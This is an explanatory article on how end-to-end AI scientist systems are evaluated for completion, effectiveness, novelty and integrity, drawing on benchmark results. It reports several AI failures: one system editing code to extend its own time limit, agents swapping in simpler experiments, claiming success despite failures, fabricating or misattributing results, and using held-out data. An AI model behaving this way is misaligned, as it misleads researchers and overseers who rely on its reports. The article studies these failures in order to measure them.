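# Evaluating end-to-end AI scientist systems by executability, effectiveness and novelty

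## What an end-to-end AI scientist system does and what its evaluators score

An end-to-end AI scientist system is software built on large language models that carries out a research project and writes the paper with little or no human help. A person supplies the topic, sometimes with starting code or a dataset, and the system produces an idea, a program to test it, experimental results and a manuscript. Evaluators score executability (whether the run finished with working experiments and a paper), effectiveness (whether the system's method outperforms existing ones) and novelty (whether the idea is new relative to earlier literature).

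*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) traces the current line of work to 2022. For about two years, developers automated single steps, such as writing data-analysis code or turning a description of a biology experiment into a laboratory protocol. In 2024 they began to join the steps. That August, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners released the best-known of the resulting systems with the paper *The AI Scientist* (2024). Nature published the journal version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Most of what follows about the system comes from that version, which describes each stage in enough detail to follow a project through it.

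The developers chose machine learning as the field of research because its experiments typically run entirely on a computer. Evaluators can therefore rerun the code and score its output automatically. This also explains why the evidence is biased toward computing. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of the evaluation literature, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that many of the available benchmarks concern computer science and machine learning, and that other disciplines are covered less.

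### From topic to paper

The AI Scientist has two versions. In the template-based version, a person provides a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare's works, and the system modifies it. The template-free version, which other papers call AI Scientist-v2, writes its own code from the start.

The system starts with an archive of ideas, and a language model adds to it in batches that vary or extend the ideas already there. Each idea is a structured record with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, refining its queries each time, and discards any idea that too closely resembles published work. The template-free version searches the literature earlier, while forming the proposal.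 Both versions pass the remaining ideas and their plans to the next stage. Because the system itself produces the novelty score and runs the literature check, an evaluator has to judge novelty independently.

In the template-based version, the plan contains up to five experiments, run one after another. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the program for each experiment. If the program crashes, the system sends Aider the error log so it can patch the code, allowing up to four further attempts per experiment. Each run is limited to two hours. After every experiment, the model adds notes to a journal of measurements, plots and observations. The system uses this journal to guide the remaining experiments and later to write the paper.

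The template-free version replaces this sequence with a tree search. Each node holds one experiment's script, results, plots, status and any error message. A node counts as "buggy" if the script fails or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, such as a missing legend. The system expands several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones and refining those that worked. It goes through four phases: building a basic prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each phase, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next phase starts from its code. Some nodes only repeat an experiment from a different random starting point, so the paper can report an average and a spread.

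Next, the model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from the notes and plots. It spends up to 20 rounds searching for papers to cite and writes a short justification for each citation. In the template-based version, the system compiles the document and has up to five rounds to correct errors before it outputs a PDF. A complete template-free project takes from several hours to more than 15.

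In the last stage, a program called the Automated Reviewer evaluates the manuscript. It writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then a combined verdict with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and a decision to accept or reject. The Automated Reviewer is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares work in place of a human. Human reviewers have also judged the system's papers, at a conference workshop. The Automated Reviewer reads only the manuscript, not the code, logs or journal. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures, and these may be impossible to notice from the manuscript alone.

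Other systems arrange the same work differently. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), which compares several of them, lists an iterative cycle with built-in review, a pipeline that starts from data, and a team of cooperating agents. The systems also start with different inputs. As Zhang and colleagues stress, a system given working code faces a different research problem from one given only data, so their overall scores are hard to compare.

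### Baselines, held-out tests and rubrics

Sakana AI's newest system has three ideas that evaluators rely on built into its pipeline. The system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), begins each project with a task specification that a person writes or an agent drafts. The specification includes an initial program that serves as the baseline, which is the existing method that a new one is compared against under the same conditions. For example, an accuracy of 80% is a gain if the baseline reaches 70% and a loss if it reaches 85%.

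The specification also includes a program that scores each candidate during the search. When a system tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer, part of that score will reflect a better method and part will reflect a chance fit to the scoring data. A held-out test addresses this by scoring only the final result, on data the system had no access to while it worked. The Agentic Scientist makes this second evaluation optional. When a drafting agent sets up the task, a separate check confirms that the two evaluations share no data.

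For every hypothesis, The Agentic Scientist writes a rubric in advance, listing specific conditions for what the experiment must show or contain. A checker goes through the conditions one by one, and an attempt completes this contract only if it meets all of them. To replace the current best program, a candidate must run correctly and score strictly higher. Lange and colleagues keep the two decisions independent, so an attempt can complete its contract without beating the current best program, and vice versa.

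### Three scores from one benchmark

*NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) presents both a system and a benchmark that reports all three properties side by side. The system keeps reusable procedures and a memory of past projects, and trains its planning model on the user's feedback. The paper compares it with four others on 20 tasks in seven domains: language, vision, combinations of the two, tables, time series, graphs and audio. The others were AI Scientist-v2; AI-Researcher, which breaks concepts into small units and links formulas to code; DeepScientist, which treats discovery as a long search towards a goal; and EvoScientist, whose agents store strategies from earlier projects.

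They define executability as the share of runs that complete every stage, with experiments that execute and a finished paper. Effectiveness is the average task accuracy of the produced method. Novelty, which they call innovation, is the idea's originality relative to prior work, which an LLM judge rates from 1 to 10. They also score writing quality and how well the output follows the user's requirements. NanoResearch went through the tasks three times, carrying over what it had stored from one round to the next.

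| System | Executability | Effectiveness | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Researcher | 0.500 | 0.2849 | 2.953 |
| DeepScientist | 0.900 | 0.5634 | 3.934 |
| EvoScientist | 0.750 | 0.5779 | 4.555 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0.500 | 0.6238 | 3.958 |
| NanoResearch, round 1 | 1.000 | 0.6844 | 4.960 |
| NanoResearch, round 2 | 1.000 | 0.7320 | 5.164 |
| NanoResearch, round 3 | 1.000 | 0.7548 | 5.645 |

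From the first round on, NanoResearch scores highest on every measure. Among the other four systems, DeepScientist finishes most often, AI Scientist-v2 has the highest accuracy although it finishes only half its runs, and EvoScientist scores highest for novelty.

A correlation measures how closely two such columns move together, from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise together along a straight line, at -1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The correlation between executability and effectiveness in the table is about 0.59, using NanoResearch's first-round scores. It drops to about 0.22 without AI-Researcher, which is low on both. Five systems are too few to establish how the two properties relate.

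A more basic problem with the effectiveness column is that it averages accuracy across different tasks without subtracting a baseline. An accuracy of 0.90 may be poor where every standard method reaches 0.95, and 0.40 may be excellent on a problem with a hundred possible answers. For some problems, accuracy is not the natural measure. One of the three sample papers that Xu and colleagues reproduce is about regression, where a method predicts a quantity and the size of its error matters.

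The definition also does not specify how unfinished runs count toward the average. They cannot all count as zero, because AI Scientist-v2 finished ten of 20 tasks, and those ten would then need an average accuracy of about 1.25, above the maximum of 1, to produce the reported 0.6238. So the average either leaves out some unfinished runs or includes methods from runs that failed later, perhaps during writing. If it leaves them out, the figure for AI Scientist-v2 may cover only half the tasks, possibly the easier half, while the figure for NanoResearch covers them all.

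The novelty score measures less than its definition implies, because the judge is instructed to compare each idea primarily with the handful of standard methods supplied as baselines in the task. An idea that differs from all of them can still have been published elsewhere years ago. The tasks hold the scores down, since the prompt used to generate them specified "realistic incremental research problems". A score of 5 to 6 means one clear local change, such as a new module or a recombination of known parts, and even the best average in the table falls within that range.

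That prompt went to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which wrote all 20 tasks while role-playing 20 scientists. Claude then gave NanoResearch feedback after each stage in the same roles. A Claude model also writes NanoResearch's papers. An advantage of generated tasks is that they all come with public data, named baselines and a measurable outcome, but working scientists' problems are often less tidy. A system tuned to please a simulated user may also do worse with a real one.

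Xu and colleagues built NanoResearch, one of the five systems compared, designed the benchmark around its speciality of adapting to a user, and ran the competing systems themselves. None of this implies unfair treatment, and every system had the same tasks and metrics. But developers know how to get their own software through a difficult installation and may not know the equivalent tricks for someone else's, so a rival system's completion rate of 0.5 partly measures how well another team could run it. Round 1 is the fairer comparison with the other systems' single results, because by Rounds 2 and 3 NanoResearch had already worked on the same tasks.

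Xu and colleagues also checked their results with three PhD researchers, who each brought one research task, ran all five systems and rated the outputs. NanoResearch again had the highest novelty score, 6 in the first round against 5 for DeepScientist. In the paper's table, EvoScientist was slightly ahead on accuracy in round 1, 0.6537 to 0.6466, and NanoResearch passed it in round 2, although the text describes NanoResearch as ahead on every dimension from round 1. Executability did not separate the systems, because all five completed all three tasks, including the two that had finished only half of the generated ones. Three tasks cannot overturn a result from 20, since a system that finishes half its runs will complete three out of three one time in eight.

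## Executability, the share of runs that finish the pipeline

Executability depends on what counts as a finished run. Xu and colleagues require working experiments and a paper, but other evaluators use terms such as "success rate" or "completed papers" for criteria that are easier or harder to meet. A system that scores 80% in one paper may therefore be weaker than one that scores 30% in another.

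### Code that runs and tasks that are solved

A program can run to the end and still give the wrong answer. ScienceAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark, has 102 tasks in which a model writes a self-contained Python program to analyse scientific data. It scores whether the program runs and, separately, whether its output passes checks specific to the task. Zhang and colleagues cite results for a Claude model that debugged its own code. Its programs ran on 92.2% of the tasks (about 94) and solved 32.4% (about 33), so on about 61 tasks the code ran but gave an inadequate result. Both figures come from the best of three attempts, so the rates for a single attempt would probably be lower.

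A system can also pass one stage without finishing the pipeline. In PaperBench, agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch and receive separate marks for writing the code, running it and matching the published results. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the marks for running code and 0.7% of those for matching results. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes another end-to-end system, likewise uses one score for whether experiments run to completion with valid outputs and another for the quality of the finished paper.

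### When a run ends

A completion rate depends on what ends a run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ends a run when the agent commits to a final report or uses up its budget. NanoResearch's debugging loop patches the code until it executes or the retries run out. Under either rule, a slow system that fails on a small budget can succeed on a larger one.

In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the test software stopped each agent after 20 minutes and graded whatever code change existed at that point. Of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 already contained a correct change. Those 22 would count as successes in a measure of code correctness, but all 81 would count as failures in a measure of whether agents finish on their own.

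The time limit also has to be one the system cannot change. In the 2024 trials of *The AI Scientist*, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

Evaluators also differ on which runs they include in the denominator. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science tasks, defines a run as everything from the starting repository to the final submission. The provider of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, refused two runs before they reached a submission, and the benchmark counts both as failures. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark in single-cell biology, instead divides by completed runs. Its best combination of model and software passed 16 of 63 completed runs. For example, a system that starts 20 runs, finishes 12 and gets 6 right would score 50% if the denominator is completed runs, but 30% if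 it is all runs.

### Stages, retries and small samples

A pipeline fails if any stage fails, so its completion rate is the product of the success rates of its stages, each calculated among the runs that reached that stage. If each of five stages succeeds 95% of the time, the completion rate is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so about 23% of runs fail even though no single stage looks unreliable. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, 41% of runs fail.

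Retries raise the completion rate. Suppose a stage succeeds 60% of the time and the system may retry it twice. If the attempts are independent, the stage fails only if all three attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. A pipeline of five such stages would finish 8% of its runs without retries and 72% with them. Because the same software can produce either figure, a completion rate means little unless the retry limit is reported with it.

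Retries usually help less than they would if attempts were independent, because a system that misreads an error will often misread it again. In the extreme case, 60% of topics always work, 40% never do, and retries add nothing. MLE-bench, which turns 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle into offline tasks, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview reached a medal-level score there in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts, it succeeded at least once 34.1% of the time. Eight independent attempts with a 16.9% chance each would have given 77%. A medal is harder to get than a finished run, but the same reasoning applies to both.

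The number of runs limits what a rate can show. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A system that completes 14 of 20 runs has an observed share of 70% and a 95% confidence interval from 48.1% to 85.5%.

The NanoResearch comparison also used 20 tasks. The intervals are 30% to 70% for AI-Researcher and AI Scientist-v2, which each finished half of the tasks, 53% to 89% for EvoScientist (75% finished), 70% to 97% for DeepScientist (90%), and 84% to 100% for NanoResearch (100%). These results separate NanoResearch from the two systems that finished half their runs, but 20 tasks are too few to rank EvoScientist against DeepScientist. Even the perfect score is compatible with a system that fails 16% of the time. The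 formula also assumes independent runs, so several runs on the same task carry less information than the same number of runs on different tasks.

Readers can also find problems in a reported completion rate by checking whether the number of runs could produce it. One run on each of 20 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.05. When Xu and colleagues removed parts of NanoResearch to see what each contributed, they reported completion rates such as 0.849 and 0.968, which must come from more runs or some form of partial credit.

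### Where The AI Scientist lost its runs

*The AI Scientist* (2024) reported how many ideas dropped out at each stage. Four language models each produced about 50 ideas for each of three starting programs. The table gives totals across the three programs.

| Model | Ideas | Accepted as novel | Experiments completed | Papers completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 |
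| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 |
| All four | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 |

The system completed papers for 47% of all ideas, and for 56% of those that passed its own novelty check. The second figure is the better estimate of executability, since the system drops the other ideas on purpose. Of the 515 ideas that passed, 198 failed during the experiments and another 27 failed during writing. GPT-4o accounted for 24 of the writing failures, because it often wrote LaTeX (the manuscript's typesetting code) that would not compile.

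A "completed paper" here is a manuscript that compiles. DeepSeek Coder completed papers for 72% of accepted ideas, the highest rate, and Llama came second with 67%. But the developers found that papers from both models often lacked sections and results. They considered Claude's papers the best, although Claude completed only 57%.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports the first thorough outside test of the system. The researchers used GPT-4o and a small recommender program, which took them about 15 hours to prepare in the required format. The system attempted 12 ideas, ten of its own and two they supplied, with up to five rounds of coding per idea. Five ideas (42%) failed because of coding errors it could not fix. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same code, so its retries were far from independent.

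Seven of the 12 attempted experiments ran, and all seven led to a manuscript, for a completion rate of 58%. The Wilson interval runs from 32% to 81%, so the result agrees with the developers' own figures but doesn't confirm them very precisely. Four of the seven manuscripts had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated passages or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here", so counting only intact papers could have cut the number of completed runs to as few as three. Beel and colleagues also found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts, which no completion rate detects.

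### Projects that drift or stop short

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) followed four machine-learning projects through a pipeline of six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. One project failed while the system was building the experiments, and two failed when it evaluated the results. The fourth, about detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, produced a paper accepted by the Agents4Science 2025 conference.

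They list six recurring problems:

- The models fell back on outdated libraries and standard data formats from their training data, even against explicit instructions.
- They replaced difficult experiments with simpler ones.
- They lost track of earlier decisions in long projects.
- They declared success despite obvious failures.
- They lacked knowledge of the specific field.
- They designed experiments with poor scientific judgement.

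The habit of simplifying matters most for executability, because it can turn a failed run into a finished one. In one project, the agent ran into time limits after only 1% of the training steps, then rewrote the training program around a simpler, more familiar method. A system that did this every time would complete many runs without testing the ideas it started with.

The one-in-four rate is very uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 5% to 70%. It also depends partly on how long Trehan and Chopra were willing to continue, since they ended most of the failed experiments themselves. The successful project also had human help at the end, with two rounds of joint editing to improve the flow and tone down overoptimistic claims.

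*FrontierChallenge* (2026), from the AI developer Apodex, is larger and stricter. It has 97 public tasks in areas such as quantum chemistry, materials and life science. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It must measure the open area in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups statistically, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. An agent passes a task only if it satisfies the complete rubric, which in practice means scoring at least 99.9 out of 100. Passing is harder than finishing a run because the results must be correct, but the agent does not have to come up with a research question.

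OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 tied for the highest pass rate, at 20.6% (20 of 97 tasks), while average scores across all configurations ranged from 67.5 to 87.9. In electrochemistry, the highest average score was 94.9, but no system passed a single task. Such gaps are expected when a system must meet every requirement to pass a task. For example, a task with 12 equally weighted requirements, each met independently 88% of the time, would have an average score of 88 but a pass rate of only 22%.

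The agents' own statements were little help in spotting failures. Of the 849 failing runs with Claude Code, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that used words suggesting completion, as did 90.1% of the passing runs. Only about 109 of the roughly 750 runs with such a message (14.5%) had passed, barely above the pass rate of 12.5% across all 970 runs. Tool errors were no better a guide, since 94.2% of the passing runs and 80.7% of the failing ones had at least one. *FrontierChallenge* covers one run per task for each configuration, so small differences in rank are uncertain, but this hardly affects a pattern across hundreds of runs.

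*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tested nine systems that had to establish a set of research claims. An evaluator confirmed only 14 of the 90 required claims in the first run, and the systems' own progress reports did not reliably show which ones.

### Completion with and without supplied code

Some of these results involve old models, and newer systems can finish every run, though not all of them do. NanoResearch completed all 20 of its tasks. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports no failed runs for Claude Code in three passes through a benchmark of published studies. Agents in that benchmark receive the original code and data, so they only have to get an existing analysis working, yet OpenAI's Codex still failed on 17.8% of the tasks.

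Rates are lower for systems that have to write the research code themselves. *ScientistTwo*, published in September 2026, reports that its system successfully carried out research on 86 of 107 problems (80.4%). That is well above the 56% from 2024, but the problems and the definition were different. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), people supplied ScientistTwo with problems from published papers, along with their datasets and metrics.

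In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) gave agents ten research problems, once with the code of a published method and once without it. The agents beat the published method in 84% of attempts with the code and 74% without. Winning requires a working program, so at least 84% and 74% of attempts must have produced one. The ten-point drop could include both programs that failed to run and programs that ran but lost, so it is unclear how much of it comes from failures to run.

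*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a research question and incomplete starter code for each of 461 tasks. Agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as design or implementation, but produced a complete, executable experiment only 0.5% of the time. Those experiments date from 2025, and current models would very likely do better, but full completion remains uncommon on strict tests of the newest models. On *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), where agents reproduce published papers from several disciplines, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra averaged 59% partial credit and exceeded the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 of 93 tasks.

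The reasons for failure seem to have changed. In May 2025, Zhu and colleagues argued that the main bottleneck for AI scientists was implementation, meaning the ability to write and run the experiments that test an idea. By November 2026, the best configuration on *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, still passed only 46 of 168 runs. But experts who reviewed those runs found that the most common weakness was a lack of rigour, such as checking a result against itself, followed by missing expert intuition. Execution mistakes and gaps in knowledge were less common.

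Fei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 800 runs in which agents started with only a research question and an empty workspace. Engineering problems made up 7.9% of the 12,712 failures they recorded, or about 1,000 problems, an average of more than one per run. Many of these did not stop the run. The rate of crashes, broken commands and missing files varied widely between systems, and Fei and colleagues point out that these differences do not show up in benchmarks with a ready-made environment.

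Finishing is close to routine for the best agents when they receive working code and the criterion is loose, but much less certain when they have to build the experiment and deliver everything the task requires. Even a completion rate of 80% affects the other measures. For example, *ScientistTwo* compares its performance gains with those of another system, AutoSOTA, across the cases in which each succeeded. A system that drops its hardest problems can look better in such a comparison than one that completes them all.

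## Whether a finished run did the work it reports

A run can count as complete even if its paper contains wrong or invented numbers, like those Beel and colleagues found in The AI Scientist's manuscripts. Evaluators therefore also need to check integrity, meaning whether the work a paper reports matches the agent's code and logs. If a system finishes 90% of its runs but misreports the work in half of the resulting papers, only 45% of its runs end in an accurate paper.

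Fabrication means reporting a result that no computation produced, such as an accuracy for a model the agent never trained. Misattribution means reporting a real number under the wrong experiment, metric or run. A paper can also claim work that never happened, such as ten repetitions when the logs record nine. Integrity requires only that the paper match the record, so a paper that accurately reports the output of buggy code passes, even though its result is wrong. A paper fails if the agent accidentally copied a figure from the wrong row, although few people would call that fraud. Evaluators can rarely infer motive from the logs, so they score the mismatch regardless of intent.

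### Results written over failed experiments

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research topics from workshops at the main machine-learning conferences. To keep the experiments manageable, they gave only ten of these to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with an idea and a proposal already written. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment described.

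In one case the researchers traced through the execution logs, the experiment had failed to run, and the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. This happened even when they had explicitly told the agent not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers, who mostly read the manuscripts, caught some cases because the values were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have scored about 0.5. An LLM judge that also had the code and logs caught more cases.

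Ten experiments with one agent are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for eight in ten is 49% to 94%. But Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a second system, AI Scientist-v2. LLM judges flagged suspect passages in its papers, and human annotators checked the evidence. Almost all the papers contained both faked results and descriptions of methods that the code did not implement.

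*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison between paper and record in its score. In its end-to-end tasks, an agent starts from a research idea and has to deliver a report, the code and the files the code produced. A rubric lists the steps the project requires, and an LLM judge looks for each step in all three. A step passes only if at least one of them supports it and none contradicts it. According to Zhang and colleagues, 16% of these assessments concerned a step that would have passed on the report alone but that the code or output files contradicted. Some of the 16% may be the judge's own errors, since 46 of 50 scores were correct in a human spot check.

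The benchmark also includes a control called Faker, which executes nothing. Faker still earned credit for some steps, though it never completed a whole task. A real agent's average score is therefore evidence of research ability only to the extent that it exceeds Faker's. The best real agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, but no agent completed every step in more than 5% of tasks.

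### Nine agents on 15 unpublished problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested much newer agents on open problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, took 15 of their own papers and proposed follow-ups that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to reduce the number of random probes needed to train a model of molecular forces. About half of the problems, including the quantum one, are exploratory and have no single metric to improve.

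Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification stating every condition the follow-up had to meet, and had to return a paper, code and execution logs. The agents had internet access, computing resources chosen in consultation with the scientists, and no time limit. If an agent stopped before judging its submission complete, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds. Hidden criteria and short deadlines therefore cannot explain the failures.

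Claude-Opus-5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' requirements, and the scientists corrected them line by line, making 112 edits. The rubrics cover three conditions:

- Integrity: the submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- Completeness: the submission includes everything the specification requires, such as training logs for each run or a plan written before the evaluation.
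- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's own conditions for a successful follow-up.

For each condition *k*, the score is the fraction of rubric items passed:

p_k = items passed for condition k / all items for condition k

Strict grading requires p_k = 1, and a looser version requires p_k ≥ 0.9. A submission that passes 19 of 20 items scores 0.95, so it passes the looser version but not the strict one. A submission counts as valid only if it meets all three conditions under strict grading.

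The nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. None was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed on integrity and the share of individual items passed. The last column combines the items for completeness and sufficiency.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing integrity, strict | Papers passing integrity, 90% | Other items passed |
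| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 83.6% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 74.9% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

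Newer models did much better than their predecessors. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and Claude-Opus-5.5 passed on 4, compared with none for Claude-Opus-5. Claude-Opus-5.5 passed slightly more integrity items than GPT-5.6-Sol but had fewer clean papers, because its failures were spread over more papers.

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two presented results typed into the code as if a program had computed them. In 23 submissions, the agent used held-out data during development, which can inflate a test score.

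Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch script covered only one size. It built its completion check from the script's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. A paper can therefore claim work that never happened even if the agent invents no numbers.

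Only one submission, written by GPT-6-Astra, was complete under strict grading, and it also passed the integrity check. No submission met the scientist's conditions for success.

### The effect of strict grading

Under strict grading, one bad item fails a paper, and many human papers might fail too. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, cites a check of published psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. Lee and colleagues report no grades for human-written follow-ups under the same rubrics, so it is unclear how many would pass.

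Few of the integrity failures come down to a single missed item. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity items across the 135 submissions, or about 18 per paper, so a paper can usually miss one and still meet the 90% threshold. At that threshold 31 papers pass, compared with 21 that missed nothing, and 104 still fail. All ten additional papers come from the three agents that already had some papers with no missed items. The other six agents missed at least a third of their integrity items, which is about six per paper.

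The objection is stronger for the other two conditions. 128 submissions lacked some required file or record, and a missing plan is less serious than an invented result. At the 90% threshold, GPT-6-Astra had eight complete papers instead of one, and 12 papers from four agents met the scientists' conditions for success. But a valid paper must meet all three conditions, so an agent can't have more valid papers than its lowest count on any one condition. At most eight of the 135 papers would therefore be valid at 90%.

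### How far to trust the automated judge

These verdicts come from an LLM judge, GPT-6-Astra, which is also the model the highest-scoring agent uses. The judge graded every submission four times, and an item passed overall only if it passed in at least three gradings.

To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to each original paper, then split their comments into separate criticisms. The judge's verdicts matched the scientists' on all 41 points about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. The scientists also named 133 weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The rubrics covered 125 of these, and the judge's verdicts matched on 104. Agreement was lowest on scientific quality and impact, where the rubrics covered 55 of 73 criticisms and the verdicts matched on 35. One scientist objected that the papers "do not tell a story", which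 is hard to turn into a rubric item.

These results support the judge's verdicts on whether a paper achieved its goal, but they provide little evidence about its integrity verdicts, because none of the questions asked the scientists to compare a paper with its logs. Lee and colleagues also measured the judge's consistency, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong. GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 86.5% of 52 submissions, compared with 69.2% for Claude-Opus-5.5.

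Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this more directly by regrading 30 submissions with Claude-Opus-5.5, using the same prompt and rubrics. Claude-Opus-5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. If Claude-Opus-5.5 overturned verdicts at the same rate across the whole benchmark, about 50 of the 135 papers would pass instead of 21, but most would still fail.

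Both judges found the fewest integrity faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight ones. Claude-Opus-5.5 was most lenient towards the agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the differences in leniency between the groups were small enough to be chance. The order of the groups is therefore better supported than the exact count of 114 failures.

### Tracing a number to a log entry

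Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers by hand, labelling 256 from 18 submissions. Of these, 158 came from the result the paper described, and 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. The remaining 53 were unsupported. For 47 of them, the value appeared in the agent's files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and for the other six the annotators found no source. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the files but belong to a different result. For example, one paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of the proposed method, but the figure belonged to the baseline.

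They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than fabrication. This is less certain than it looks, because result files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match an entry by chance. In their test, 88% of deliberately wrong values matched at least one entry. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, and the matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. The baseline's fidelity is a convincing case of misattribution, but the match doesn't show where the multiplier came from. The 81% is therefore closer to an upper limit on misattribution than an estimate of it.

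For the same reason, searching the files for a reported number is almost useless as a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the label on the log entry. One paper in the sample reported that a quantity called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits, and the program traced the number as follows:

1. It read the paper's source file and extracted every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. With each number it stored the nearby words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
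2. It collected the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels. It skipped the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because repeating a number in prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It kept the entries that round to the reported value. With four decimal places, an entry has to lie within 0.00005 of 0.8749. Two entries did, including 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".
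4. It scored how well the words around the claim matched those attached to each entry, ignoring entries from large blocks of raw data. The best match scored 0.38, above the required minimum of 0.12.
5. It repeated the search with ten false values between 0.8739 and 0.8759. None scored as high as the real one, so a coincidence was unlikely and the program certified the number.

The score in step 4 is

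s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

where C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words attached to the entry. For example, if the claim has nine words, the two sets share four, and together they contain 11 different words, the score is 4/√99 ≈ 0.40. In another paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. A human annotator also judged that the number came from the wrong source.

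Of the 85 labelled numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but it certifies only about a third of all traceable numbers. In a held-out test sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct. Claude-Opus-5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. On the claims kept out of tuning, the two methods together accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

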